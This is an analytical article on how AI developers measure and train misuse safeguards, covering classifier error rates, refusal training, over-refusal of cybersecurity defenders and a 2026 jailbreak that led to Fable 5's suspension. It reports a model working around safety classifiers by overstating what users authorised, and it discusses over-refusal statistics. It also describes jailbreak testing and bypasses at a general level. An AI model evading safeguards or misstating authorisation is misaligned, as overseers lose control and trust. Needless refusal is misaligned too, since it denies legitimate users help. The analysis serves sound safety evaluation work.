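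| GPT-5.6 monitor, cybersecurity | Not given | 19.4% | Deliberately difficult cases |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards, biology | 1% | 33.8% | SecureBio's prompts |
| GPT-6 Astra with safeguards, biology | 4.7% | 17.1% | SecureBio's prompts |
| Anthropic's weapons filter | At most about 0.05% | Not given as a rate | A month of real traffic |
| Fable 5 self-assessment | 1% | 22% | Conversations judged by a stronger classifier |

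OpenAI reports only the share of high-risk activity caught by the monitor that checks GPT-5.6's conversations. The test mixes borderline cases from real use, conversations that OpenAI's investigators wanted the monitor to find, and synthetic examples. These cases were chosen to be challenging, so the monitor may well do better on ordinary harmful requests. But without a false-positive rate, the figures can't show whether the monitor separates attackers from defenders.

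OpenAI publishes both error rates for its models' own refusals in biology. Between two generations, needless refusals fell while unsafe answers rose. GPT-5.4 refused 30.4% of the benign requests in OpenAI's test, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 1.1%. From the older model to the newer one, unsafe answers rose from 3.9% to 5.7% on the most severe requests and from 4.5% to 8.9% on dual-use ones.

SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, measured both errors with the safeguards switched on. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a refusal rate of 66% on high-risk prompts, compared with over 90% for the best models on the same test. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 82.9% of harmful requests and allowed 95.3% of benign ones, down from 99% for its predecessor. Astra missed about half as many harmful requests as its predecessor but blocked nearly five times as many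 benign ones.

Whether that was an improvement depends on the base rate and on the ratio of H to B. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and that SecureBio's rates apply to all the requests. Astra would stop about 17 more harmful requests than GPT-5.6 Sol and block about 37,000 more benign ones, or roughly 2,200 for each additional harmful request stopped. Someone should then prefer Astra's safeguards to the older ones only if they put H above roughly 2,200 times B. The test prompts aren't a sample of real traffic, so the 2,200 is only illustrative. SecureBio noted that the answers GPT-5.6 Sol gave instead of refusing varied in risk, so not every miss would have helped an attacker.

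Anthropic's best figure for how often its filter refuses benign users is 0.05%, from a trial that Cunningham and colleagues ran in December 2025. It counts all refusals, including correct ones, so the false-positive rate can't be much higher. An earlier version of the filter refused 0.38%. On harmful requests that the filter misses, the researchers report that testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. This measures how hard it is to find a jailbreak that works on most of a set of dangerous questions, and it can't be converted into the share of harmful requests that get through.

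*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives both rates for a different Anthropic safeguard, in which Fable 5 assesses the safety of each conversation right after it responds. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Harmful conversations that both overlook aren't counted as misses, so the true miss rate could be higher. A 1% false-positive rate would mean about 10,000 false alarms in a million benign conversations, which is more tolerable here than in a blocking filter because the user has already received an answer.

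Anthropic mostly uses relative terms to describe false positives from the filters that block requests to its Fable models. In its billing rules, it identifies biology, distillation (training another model on Claude's answers) and frontier AI development as the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. Cybersecurity is not among them. On the *Claude Fable 5.2* product page, Anthropic tells customers that less capable models will answer "many" queries about cybersecurity and biology.

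A low average can also hide a very high rate in one field. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small anonymous test, put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5. The filter blocked 43 of them, including all 15 on high-school biology, one of which was about natural selection in giraffes. It blocked none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics or the 15 on computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The overall rate of 36% mostly reflects the choice of subjects, and 15 questions per subject is too few for precise estimates. The filter has changed since the test.

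A larger benchmark shows the same concentration. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5's score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when the testers counted refusals as wrong answers, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. A biology student using the model in June would have seen far more false positives than an accountant.

Miss rates depend on who is sending the requests. An attacker can keep rewording a request until it gets through, so the miss rate on a fixed set of cases is not an upper limit on a determined attacker's success rate. In every round of testing before GPT-5.6's launch, the UK's AI Security Institute found jailbreaks that worked across many cybersecurity tasks, often within hours. Its testers could see the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, which real attackers can't see. OpenAI worked to block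 the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

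## How the judgement is trained

To reduce both kinds of error at once, a developer has to improve the judge itself instead of moving the cut-off. Most large systems have two judges, a classifier and the main model. The classifier can only block or allow a request or answer, while the main model can also help with part of a request. Developers train the two quite differently.

### From written rules to a classifier

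Anthropic's current classifiers grew out of a method that Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The method begins with a classifier constitution, a set of plain-English rules for what the classifier should restrict and allow. (This is a different document from Anthropic's constitution for Claude.) In the chemical-weapons version, the restricted list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications. Sharma and colleagues consider the permitted list essential for limiting false positives. Without it, a classifier could easily learn to flag any text about chemistry.

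A language model without safety training then writes example requests across the categories on both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers create more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreak techniques. They also mix in ordinary harmless requests from paid contractors. Each example's label follows from the rules, so no expert has to judge it.

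One classifier learns to read requests. Another reads the model's answer as it appears and can cut it off partway. After each word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word), this second classifier gives a probability, p, that the finished answer will be harmful. Training compares every p with a label, y, which is 1 if the finished answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The penalty at each word is:

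−[y × log p + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)]

The penalty is large when the classifier is confident and wrong, and training reduces the total penalty over all the words. This causes trouble when two answers share an opening and only one later turns harmful. If half of the training answers with that opening turn harmful, the classifier gets the lowest average penalty on the opening by predicting p = 50%, even though the opening is harmless.

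Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this in training the low-compute detector in Anthropic's later system by giving most of the weight to the points where it rated harm most likely. The detector could then treat the opening as harmless and react when the dangerous part arrived. This works only because the evidence missing from the opening appears a few sentences later.

### A prototype that refused 44% of traffic

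Sharma and colleagues first tested the method on a prototype covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, meaning one strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all of a set of dangerous questions. They offered up to $15,000 for a successful report. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. None of them got all ten test questions answered in even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

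But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. The test therefore showed that a classifier could withstand a lot of skilled effort, but not that it could also remain useful to honest people.

For the next version, the researchers greatly expanded the permitted list and switched to a smaller classifier that needs less compute. They set limits on false positives, including at most half a percentage point of extra refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, then chose the cut-offs that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits.

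This version's rules covered only chemical weapons. It blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds the researchers had kept out of its training data, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and they increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

A rise of 0.38 points in 5,000 conversations is about 19 extra refusals, so the true figure could easily be 50% lower or higher. The figure also depends on how much the rules cover. With the same improved method but the prototype's broader rules on weapons, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%. The rise was more noticeable among people asking about chemistry, who are most likely to need the distinction.

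The 95% figure should also be read with care, because it covers a fixed collection of attacks. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that bug bounty participants found one universal jailbreak against the first generation of classifiers.

### What the later versions improved

The original design judged requests and answers separately, which let attackers hide a harmful meaning in the connection between them. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a classifier that reads each answer together with the request. This made the system harder to fool but more expensive, so they then added the cheap screening stage. They compared the successive designs, including a rebuilt version of the original:

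| Design | Computing cost (original = 100) | Refusals on real traffic | Serious weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, rebuilt | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Request and answer read together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 attempts |
| Same, with a small classifier screening first | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 attempts |
| Final system, with a detector inside the model | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 attempts |

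The clearest gain is that the final system needs less extra computing. Anthropic puts the increase at roughly 1% when the system protects Claude Opus 4, so there is much less reason to leave it off.

The gain in accuracy is harder to judge. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Most of that drop must have come from something other than the new design, such as different rules, training data or traffic, because the rebuilt version of the original system refused only 0.073%. The final system also refused slightly more than the two designs before it.

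The evidence on jailbreaks has a similar problem because the counts are so small. At the original design's rate, testers would have found between three and four serious weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts. If attempts succeed or fail independently, testers would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer designs together, with 8 weaknesses in about 993,000 attempts, less than half the original rate.

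None of these tests measures how well the classifiers tell defenders from attackers on ordinary dual-use work. The testers were trying to extract answers about weapons, and most of the real traffic had nothing to do with weapons. Cunningham and colleagues suggest training on data that better represents real use, and writing examples that target the intended boundary. They also found that the detector inside the model, when tested alone, flagged more benign scientific requests than the separate classifiers.

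After launch, a developer can revise the rules and repeat the whole process. Anthropic did this in August 2026 for Fable 5's biology classifier, after several weeks of rewriting the rules. The company asks users for feedback, but complaints mostly reveal legitimate requests that were wrongly blocked, because attackers who get harmful answers won't report them. A developer who relied on complaints alone would probably keep loosening the classifier, so developers also need testers and log reviews to find the harmful requests that got through.

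### Teaching the main model the policy

Developers used to train the main model's refusals mostly by example. People or other models applied a written policy to label answers as good or bad, and the model had to infer the rules from the labels. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the different method OpenAI used for its o-series reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering.

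OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that has had no safety training. It gives the model the relevant policy and a safety-related request, then records the model's reasoning and answer. A second model, which can also see the policy, filters out poor results. OpenAI then removes the policy from the remaining examples and trains the model on them, so that the model learns to recall the rules and reason about them without being shown the policy. Finally, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that follow the policy.

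OpenAI reports that o1, the first model trained this way, refused malicious jailbreak prompts more often than GPT-4o and benign prompts less often. But the right answer to each of those prompts was already settled, and dual-use requests are difficult because they lack a settled answer.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user disguised a request for advice on payments and added instructions meant to make the model comply. In its chain of thought, o1 decoded the hidden text, identified that the user wanted to avoid the police, compared this with the policy and refused. Reasoning can help in such cases because the request contains evidence of bad intent that a quick reading could miss. The request for a codebase scan contains no such evidence, so longer reasoning would not reveal the user's intent.

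### Judging the answer instead of the user

Deliberative alignment still taught the model to choose between complying and refusing. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, showed how this could fail. They used two different wordings to ask o3, another model trained this way, for the same technical details about igniting firework material from a distance. It fully answered one wording and flatly refused the slightly more suspicious one.

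Their alternative, safe-completion training, asks whether the answer is safe instead of whether the user is good. The model learns to answer harmless requests in full, to give general guidance where full detail would be dangerous, and otherwise to decline with a reason and some safer alternatives. During reinforcement learning, each answer gets a helpfulness score, h, and a safety score, s, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

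reward = h × s

Suppose a user asks for a working exploit for a flaw in their own software, and the policy restricts exploits. With invented scores, the possible answers might compare like this:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working exploit | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| An explanation of the flaw and a patch | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

A model that could only comply or refuse would gain almost nothing by choosing correctly between the first two. If it can also help partially, it has a strong incentive to find the most useful answer the policy allows.

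OpenAI also changed the policy behind the safety score. The old policy on illicit behaviour focused on whether a request sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Yuan and colleagues' policy focuses instead on whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. The model can therefore give a broad overview of how car thieves operate, but not targeted instructions. If a user states a harmful intent, such as a plan to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information that it would give to someone else.

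To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, then compared them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on benign and malicious ones. It was also more helpful, especially on malicious prompts, where its safe answers scored over a point higher on a four-point scale because it offered warnings and alternatives instead of just refusing.

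GPT-5, the first major model to use the method, produced safe answers to dual-use prompts 9 percentage points more often than o3. This is weaker evidence of the method's effect because the two models differed in many other ways.

Mistakes also became less serious. On 620 prompts about biological risk, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. A yes-or-no error rate would not show this difference, which matters a lot if most of the expected harm comes from the worst answers.

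Automated graders produced most of these results, and they judged safety by OpenAI's own policy. Human reviewers, who didn't see the policy, broadly agreed. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful 53% of the time and less helpful 30% of the time. But Yuan and colleagues chose the reviewers for their record on general professional tasks. Such reviewers can probably spot an answer that sounds dangerous more easily than a harmless-looking detail that would save an expert attacker weeks.

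The method helps most when the useful part of an answer can be separated from the dangerous part. An explanation of how a virus spreads may satisfy a student but would do little for someone building a weapon. In the codebase scan, however, a general account of common flaws is no use to the engineer, who needs to know which line of code is wrong. The intruder needs the same information, so whoever writes the policy still has to decide whether to allow that answer.

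*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of work on constructive refusals, which give explanations and safer alternatives. It aims to improve what users get when a model refuses, without changing which requests are refused. Safe completion hasn't removed the trade-off between needless refusals and unsafe answers either. OpenAI had already adopted it when needless refusals fell and unsafe answers rose between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

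### What OpenAI's Model Spec asks for

Both kinds of training depend on a written policy. OpenAI publishes its general rules as the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it changed the document's refusal style to safe completion in September 2025. An August 2026 revision was mainly about other matters, such as relationships with teenage users and clarity about what a model can do.

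OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) commits the company to never letting its models facilitate the creation of cyber, biological or nuclear weapons. Apart from such extreme cases, the model should follow instructions unless they fall into categories that call for refusal or safe completion. OpenAI acknowledges that harmful instructions are especially difficult because empowering users then conflicts directly with preventing harm.

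The document ranks instructions by authority. Neither users nor the companies that build products on OpenAI's models can override the highest rules, so a company can't unlock help that those rules forbid by claiming that all its customers are security professionals. But OpenAI can vary some lower-ranking rules according to who the user is (its example is age), and it could do the same for verified defenders.

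If two of the highest rules conflict, the model should default to inaction. That is a reasonable precaution when an answer might contribute to a catastrophe, but inaction can also cause harm if the person asking is trying to stop an attack in progress. OpenAI has since added that the document's preamble should help when it is unclear how a rule applies. This may not help much with a dual-use request, where the general goals of being useful and preventing harm conflict.

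A policy like this has to suit everyone who might plausibly send a given message. A question about how a famous computer worm spread years ago deserves an answer even if some of the people asking have bad motives, since they gain so little from it. But a model should refuse to help make a pathogen more transmissible, even if nearly everyone asking is an honest researcher. H in the earlier formula is tiny for the worm question and enormous for the pathogen request. A refusal on these grounds does not imply that the person asking has bad motives.

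A model may not follow its developer's published policy. OpenAI writes that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec and that it trains them to match it more closely.

### What each judge does better

If a new jailbreak appears or a block turns out to be far too broad, a developer can rewrite a classifier's rules and retrain it without changing the main model. Changing a policy that the main model has learned requires retraining that model, which risks altering its behaviour elsewhere.

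Separation also adds a layer of protection, because an attacker has to get past both the model and the classifier. Sharma and colleagues measured this on a sample of prompts from their testers. A model without safety training gave harmful answers about 16% of the time, and ordinary safety training reduced this only to about 14%. Adding a classifier that checks requests cut the rate to 2%, and adding one that checks answers as well cut it to 0.5%.

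These numbers probably make the classifiers look somewhat better than they would in a test of today's systems. The safety-trained model in the test came from before safe-completion training, and testers had softened many of the prompts to get past the safeguards. The separation is also less complete in Anthropic's later system, whose detector reads the main model's internal activity. Cunningham and colleagues found that this detector and a separate classifier tend to make different mistakes, so combining them works better than using either alone.

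The main model and a classifier can both read a long conversation, but the main model has more ways to respond. It can explain a flaw while withholding an exploit, or offer a patch instead. A classifier can only decide whether to intervene, so a user with a legitimate project can lose a whole answer because of one restricted paragraph. Falling back to another model reduces the damage because the user still gets an answer.

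A model flexible enough to take context into account can also respond to context that a user has invented, as happened in the scripted conversations that Yang and colleagues tested. This is a good reason to keep a stricter classifier behind the model for the most dangerous subjects, and to let the model handle more of the ordinary dual-use work.

### Labels and facts that training cannot supply

Training needs a correct answer for each example, but experts disagree on the answer for some dual-use requests, as the split ratings in Saebo and colleagues' benchmark showed. Yuan and colleagues similarly describe intent as relatively subjective, giving the example of a request to exploit a particular kind of software flaw. They acknowledge that their automated grader sometimes labelled arguably dual-use prompts malicious.

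Synthetic data can hide disagreement about what should be restricted. Once someone puts penetration testing on the restricted list, a model can write thousands of examples that all label it as restricted. A classifier trained on them may then score very well on test examples from the same source, even if many specialists dispute the rule.

More training examples can't reveal facts about the user either, as with the 990 defenders and 10 attackers who sent identical text. A reasoning model can ask the engineer whether the company has authorised the scan, but an intruder can give the same answer. Asking still helps when it clears up a misunderstanding or leads someone to reveal a bad purpose. But authorisation only counts as evidence if the developer checks it outside the conversation and passes the result to the model or the classifier.

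## Cybersecurity: refused defenders and a withdrawn model

A defender can mention authorisation in the prompt even when the developer has no way to check it. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) found in *Defensive Refusal Bias* that this may make refusal more likely. The models they studied refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that didn't.

The requests came from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Campbell and colleagues at the AI company Scale AI analysed 2,390 single-message conversations in which students asked a model for help. Every request was legitimate, so every refusal was a false positive. Of the three models, all released in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the time, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%.

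| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All 2,390 | 12.2% |
| Containing a sensitive term, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Containing no sensitive term | 11.2% |
| Claiming authorisation | 21.8% |
| Not claiming authorisation | 11.6% |
| Containing a sensitive term and claiming authorisation | 50.0% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
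| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

An automatic search for typical phrases identified refusals. It also counted generic answers and answers that told the student to consult a professional as refusals, so some of the 291 "refused" students got a little help.

The refusal rate for system hardening is the oddest. Hardening means changing a computer's settings to make it more difficult to attack, and few security tasks are less useful to an attacker. Campbell and colleagues don't explain why the models refused it so often.

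They suggest two explanations for the effect of claiming authorisation. The claim may signal that a request is sensitive, or the models may have learned that people who announce their credentials are often attempting a jailbreak.

### What set off the refusals

The 50.0% refusal rate is the most striking number in the study but has the least evidence behind it. The published rates are consistent with 118 requests containing a sensitive term, only 10 of which also claimed authorisation, and the models refusing five of those 10. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

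The same arithmetic implies that the 118 requests were compared with every other request in the dataset. Campbell and colleagues call the two groups semantically equivalent. However, a request containing "payload" is much more likely to be about malware than about reading logs, and the models never refused a request about logs. Some of the gap between 30.5% and 11.2% therefore probably comes from differences between the tasks. A fairer test would send each request twice, once with the sensitive term and once with a neutral substitute.

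The researchers came closer to such a test with authorisation. When they removed the claims of authorisation from the refused requests and sent the requests again, the refusal rate for the whole group fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. That is better evidence that the claims themselves caused some refusals. But models often answer the same prompt differently on a second try, and if only the refused requests were sent again, the rate could fall but not rise. Sending them again unchanged would have shown how much of the fall was due to chance.

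Campbell and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse. They scored each classifier by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen refused request above a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

A classifier that used embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing the meaning of a text, scored 0.827. One that used only whether a request contained a sensitive term or a claim of authorisation scored 0.572, below the 0.623 from using only the identity of the model answering, out of three. The refused requests also resembled one another. Among the 10 requests closest in meaning to a refused one, the models had refused 32.7% on average, compared with 12.3% among those closest to an answered one.

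From this, Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models react to how close a request is in meaning to harmful material, and that they aren't just matching keywords. The 0.827 is decent evidence that meaning matters, although embeddings also capture the topic, so the models could simply be refusing certain topics. The 0.572 is poor evidence that keywords don't matter. For a single yes-or-no feature, the score works out as:

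0.5 + (share of refused requests with the feature − share of answered requests with it) / 2

About 12% of the refused requests contained a sensitive term, compared with about 4% of the answered ones, which gives a score of 0.54. Even a word that nearly tripled the refusal rate would score this close to chance, because so few students used it. Nearly nine in ten refused requests contained none of the listed terms, which supports the researchers' conclusion better than the score does.

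The larger limitation is that the dataset contains no malicious requests, so Llama's 6.6% refusal rate could mean that it recognises defenders well or that it refuses hardly anyone. Requests from the professional attackers in the same contest would have made a useful comparison, although they were authorised too.

Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals put defenders at a disadvantage because attackers can switch to models without safeguards. The argument is strong for tasks that any model can do, such as explaining well-known malware. It is weaker for tasks that no model without safeguards can do, because attackers then have nothing equivalent to switch to.

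They are also concerned about autonomous defensive agents, which may have no person on hand to reword a refused request. An agent that can't finish hardening a system might leave it exposed and still report the job as done. A developer could program the agent to keep rewording a request until it is accepted, but people also look for jailbreaks this way. Anthropic has seen a version of this when its own staff used Mythos 5.1, the less restricted twin of Fable 5.1. In rare cases the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

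### Tests on newer models

The 2024 models' refusals probably came from their own training, since even Anthropic's much later Opus 4.6 had no classifier that blocked cybersecurity requests. A separate classifier now does much of the blocking on the Fable models, so the size of the effects in the student competition is weak evidence about current systems.

The pattern may have persisted, though. In CyberDualEval, which measures both errors, giving the user a legitimate role made Claude Opus 5.5 less helpful with safe requests and GPT-5.6 Terra more helpful with risky ones. Anthropic reports that one Claude model, Mythos 5.1, accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than another, Opus 5. Developers can evidently train a model to be too suspicious of such claims or too trusting.

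Most of the other figures for current models measure only one kind of error. Before Fable 5's launch, one of Anthropic's outside partners sent the model single-message requests for help with planning attacks, developing exploits and evading defences. Fable 5 complied with none of them, even when the partner added any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. For refusals of legitimate requests, Anthropic reported only that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

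A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief took that 5% to be a false-positive rate and said that legitimate security prompts had triggered the safeguards far more often in testing. The two observations are compatible, because if one session in 20 involved a blocked subject, the filter could stop all of those sessions and the overall rate would still be 5%. The practitioner said the terms that often triggered a fallback included "CVEs", the catalogue entries for publicly known flaws, which defenders mention constantly. That resembles the keyword effect in the student competition, but it is one tester's impression.

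Fable 5.1 allows a cleaner measurement because it is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with different safeguards, so a gap between their scores on harmless work most likely comes from the safeguards. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out that Anthropic's own results show a gap of 5.1 percentage points on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. Anthropic attributed the gap to the cyber safeguards, although the tasks had no cybersecurity content. The filter probably interrupted more than 5.1% of the tasks, because the fallback model can still solve some of those interrupted.

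When a classifier routes tasks to another model, users can easily mistake this for a decline in the original model. Many people thought Fable 5 had become less intelligent when it came back in July after its suspension. According to paddo, outside testers found that the model was unchanged and that a classifier was routing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

### Three weeks without Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of Project Glasswing partners doing defensive work.

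In the month before launching Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's safeguards. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief first test. Anthropic acknowledged at launch that it probably couldn't rule out universal jailbreaks.

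Researchers at Amazon then found a way around the filters. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report.

Anthropic received an export-control order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

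The order cited national security. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details, so the company had to infer that officials were worried about a jailbreak. It had received only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the jailbreak essentially involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws.

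Anthropic complied but disagreed. It argued that the flaws in the demonstration were minor, relatively simple and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It wrote that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, developers would have to stop releasing new ones, because every safeguard in the industry has similar weaknesses. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

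Within days, dozens of cybersecurity experts and executives wrote an open letter urging the government to lift the restrictions, which they thought could slow defenders down. Stokel-Walker gives two examples of how defenders had benefited from Anthropic's models. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities that it fixed in a single version of Firefox. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, used the same model to check whether several minor flaws could combine into a serious one.

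Those examples support restoring Mythos 5 more than they support restoring Fable 5. Mythos Preview was a restricted model for selected partners, whereas Fable 5's filters would have blocked much of what Cloudflare did. When Fable 5 was suspended, defenders mostly lost a better tool for ordinary work such as secure coding and reading logs.

Peter Swire, a Georgia Tech professor who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, thought the government may have wanted a complete shutdown all along and used export controls as the available legal tool. He compared the order to encryption policy in the 1990s, when the United States treated encryption software as a munition and restricted its export, then loosened many of the rules later in the decade. He also argued that American security suffers if banks and power companies in allied countries can't use the best defensive tools.

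Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. On June 26, the government allowed Mythos 5 to return for a set of US organisations. On June 30, it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on July 1. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. The commitments Anthropic published included giving government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and telling officials quickly about serious jailbreaks.

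Anthropic had also trained the new classifier to block the reported technique. According to Anthropic, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Only Anthropic's account of the center's view is public in this form.

Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI also received a request to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

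### Whether finding flaws counts as offence

Nobody disputed that the Amazon researchers had got past a filter. People disagreed about whether what they obtained was dangerous, which depends on whether finding flaws is an offensive capability when other models can find the same flaws.

As its main evidence, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. For the one flaw that came with an exploit demonstration, every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. An attacker who used the bypass would therefore have gained only what was already available elsewhere. A US order against Anthropic also does not restrict Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

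This is a good argument about the flaws described in the report, but it is less conclusive about the technique. A bypass that first exposes simple flaws might expose much harder ones in different code. To rule that out, Anthropic would have to run the technique on software whose flaws the weaker models miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the capabilities unique to Mythos-class models, but it doesn't describe such a test. Officials who wanted to act before such a test existed had a defensible reason for caution, but a much weaker one for cutting off every foreign national without explaining the problem.

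The comparison also measures uplift only by whether a weaker model can find a flaw at all, but speed and reliability matter too. An attacker would much prefer a model that finds a flaw on its first attempt to one that needs 50 attempts and raises many false alarms. In its account, Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts each model needed, or whether the testers told it where to look. Checking a known flaw is usually much easier than searching a large codebase for an unknown one.

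The exploit demonstration is harder for Anthropic to dismiss. On June 12, Anthropic mentioned only the identification of flaws, and it later described the reported behaviour as routine defensive work. But the rules it published after Fable 5's return require the filters to block exploit development, with no exception for exploits that other models can write. The demonstration therefore looks like a false negative, even if it gave an attacker no extra help. How serious the error was depends on what the code did, since code that crashes a program is much less useful to an attacker than code that takes control of it.

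Anthropic's response also fit poorly with its own argument. It had maintained that the technique produced only harmless work, yet it trained a classifier to block that work and accepted more false positives during ordinary coding. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had said could find the same flaws, so the classifier probably did little to hinder an attacker looking for them. It was more useful as a precaution against someone using the same approach to find flaws that only Fable 5 could find.

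The experts who signed the open letter could accept nearly all of this and still object to the order. They were arguing about net effect, and Mozilla's experience partly supports them. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead says that successive rounds of searching with newer Claude models have left fewer and subtler bugs in Firefox. But Mozilla has a large security team that fixes what it finds, and the benefit would be smaller for software that nobody maintains.

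### How the line moved after June

When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic's filters blocked finding vulnerabilities because the company considered it an ambiguous activity. The fuller rules it published in July were more permissive as written, because they were meant to block only searches for flaws that other widely available models would miss.

Later that month, Anthropic changed the test so that Opus 5 could look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user, but not in compiled programs. Anthropic still blocked penetration testing and exploit writing. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic expected about 85% fewer interventions than on Fable 5. On September 1, Anthropic extended the same permission to Fable 5.1, so within two months of the redeployment, it was openly allowing work very similar to what had led to the export order.

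The new test is much easier for a filter to apply, because a classifier can usually tell source code from a compiled program before the search begins. The type of file is also evidence about the user. Companies usually keep the source code of their commercial products private, so someone who has it probably works there. This inference fails for open-source software, which anyone can read, and for an intruder with a stolen copy of a private codebase.

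Anthropic's test results help explain why it was willing to allow searches and not exploits. With safeguards off, its models were about equally good at finding flaws but very different at exploiting them:

| Test | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source software: attempts that found a flaw | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| Open-source software: top score for exploiting a flaw | 4 | 13 | 17 |
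| Firefox: working exploits in 250 attempts | 131 | 221 | 245 |

The open-source test covered about 830 starting points in 228 projects, and even Mythos 5.1 reached the top score on only about 2% of them. The Firefox test was easier because the models received crashes that an earlier model had found and the browser ran without some of its usual protections.

If a less capable model finds flaws just as often as a stronger one, blocking the stronger model from searching for them protects little and inconveniences many defenders. It is more useful to block the stronger model from developing exploits, since that is where it has a lead. Anthropic made a similar point about Opus 5, which it found had improved at identifying flaws but was substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

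The policy works only if attackers find it hard to turn a flaw into an exploit. Anthropic concedes that they can sometimes build an exploit from a public vulnerability report or from the patch that fixes a flaw. An attacker could also use Fable 5.1 to find a flaw and a less guarded model to exploit it. Saebo and colleagues found that two models without Anthropic's safeguards wrote working exploits more often when given a good demonstration of the flaw. As such models improve, the separation between finding flaws and exploiting them will offer less protection.

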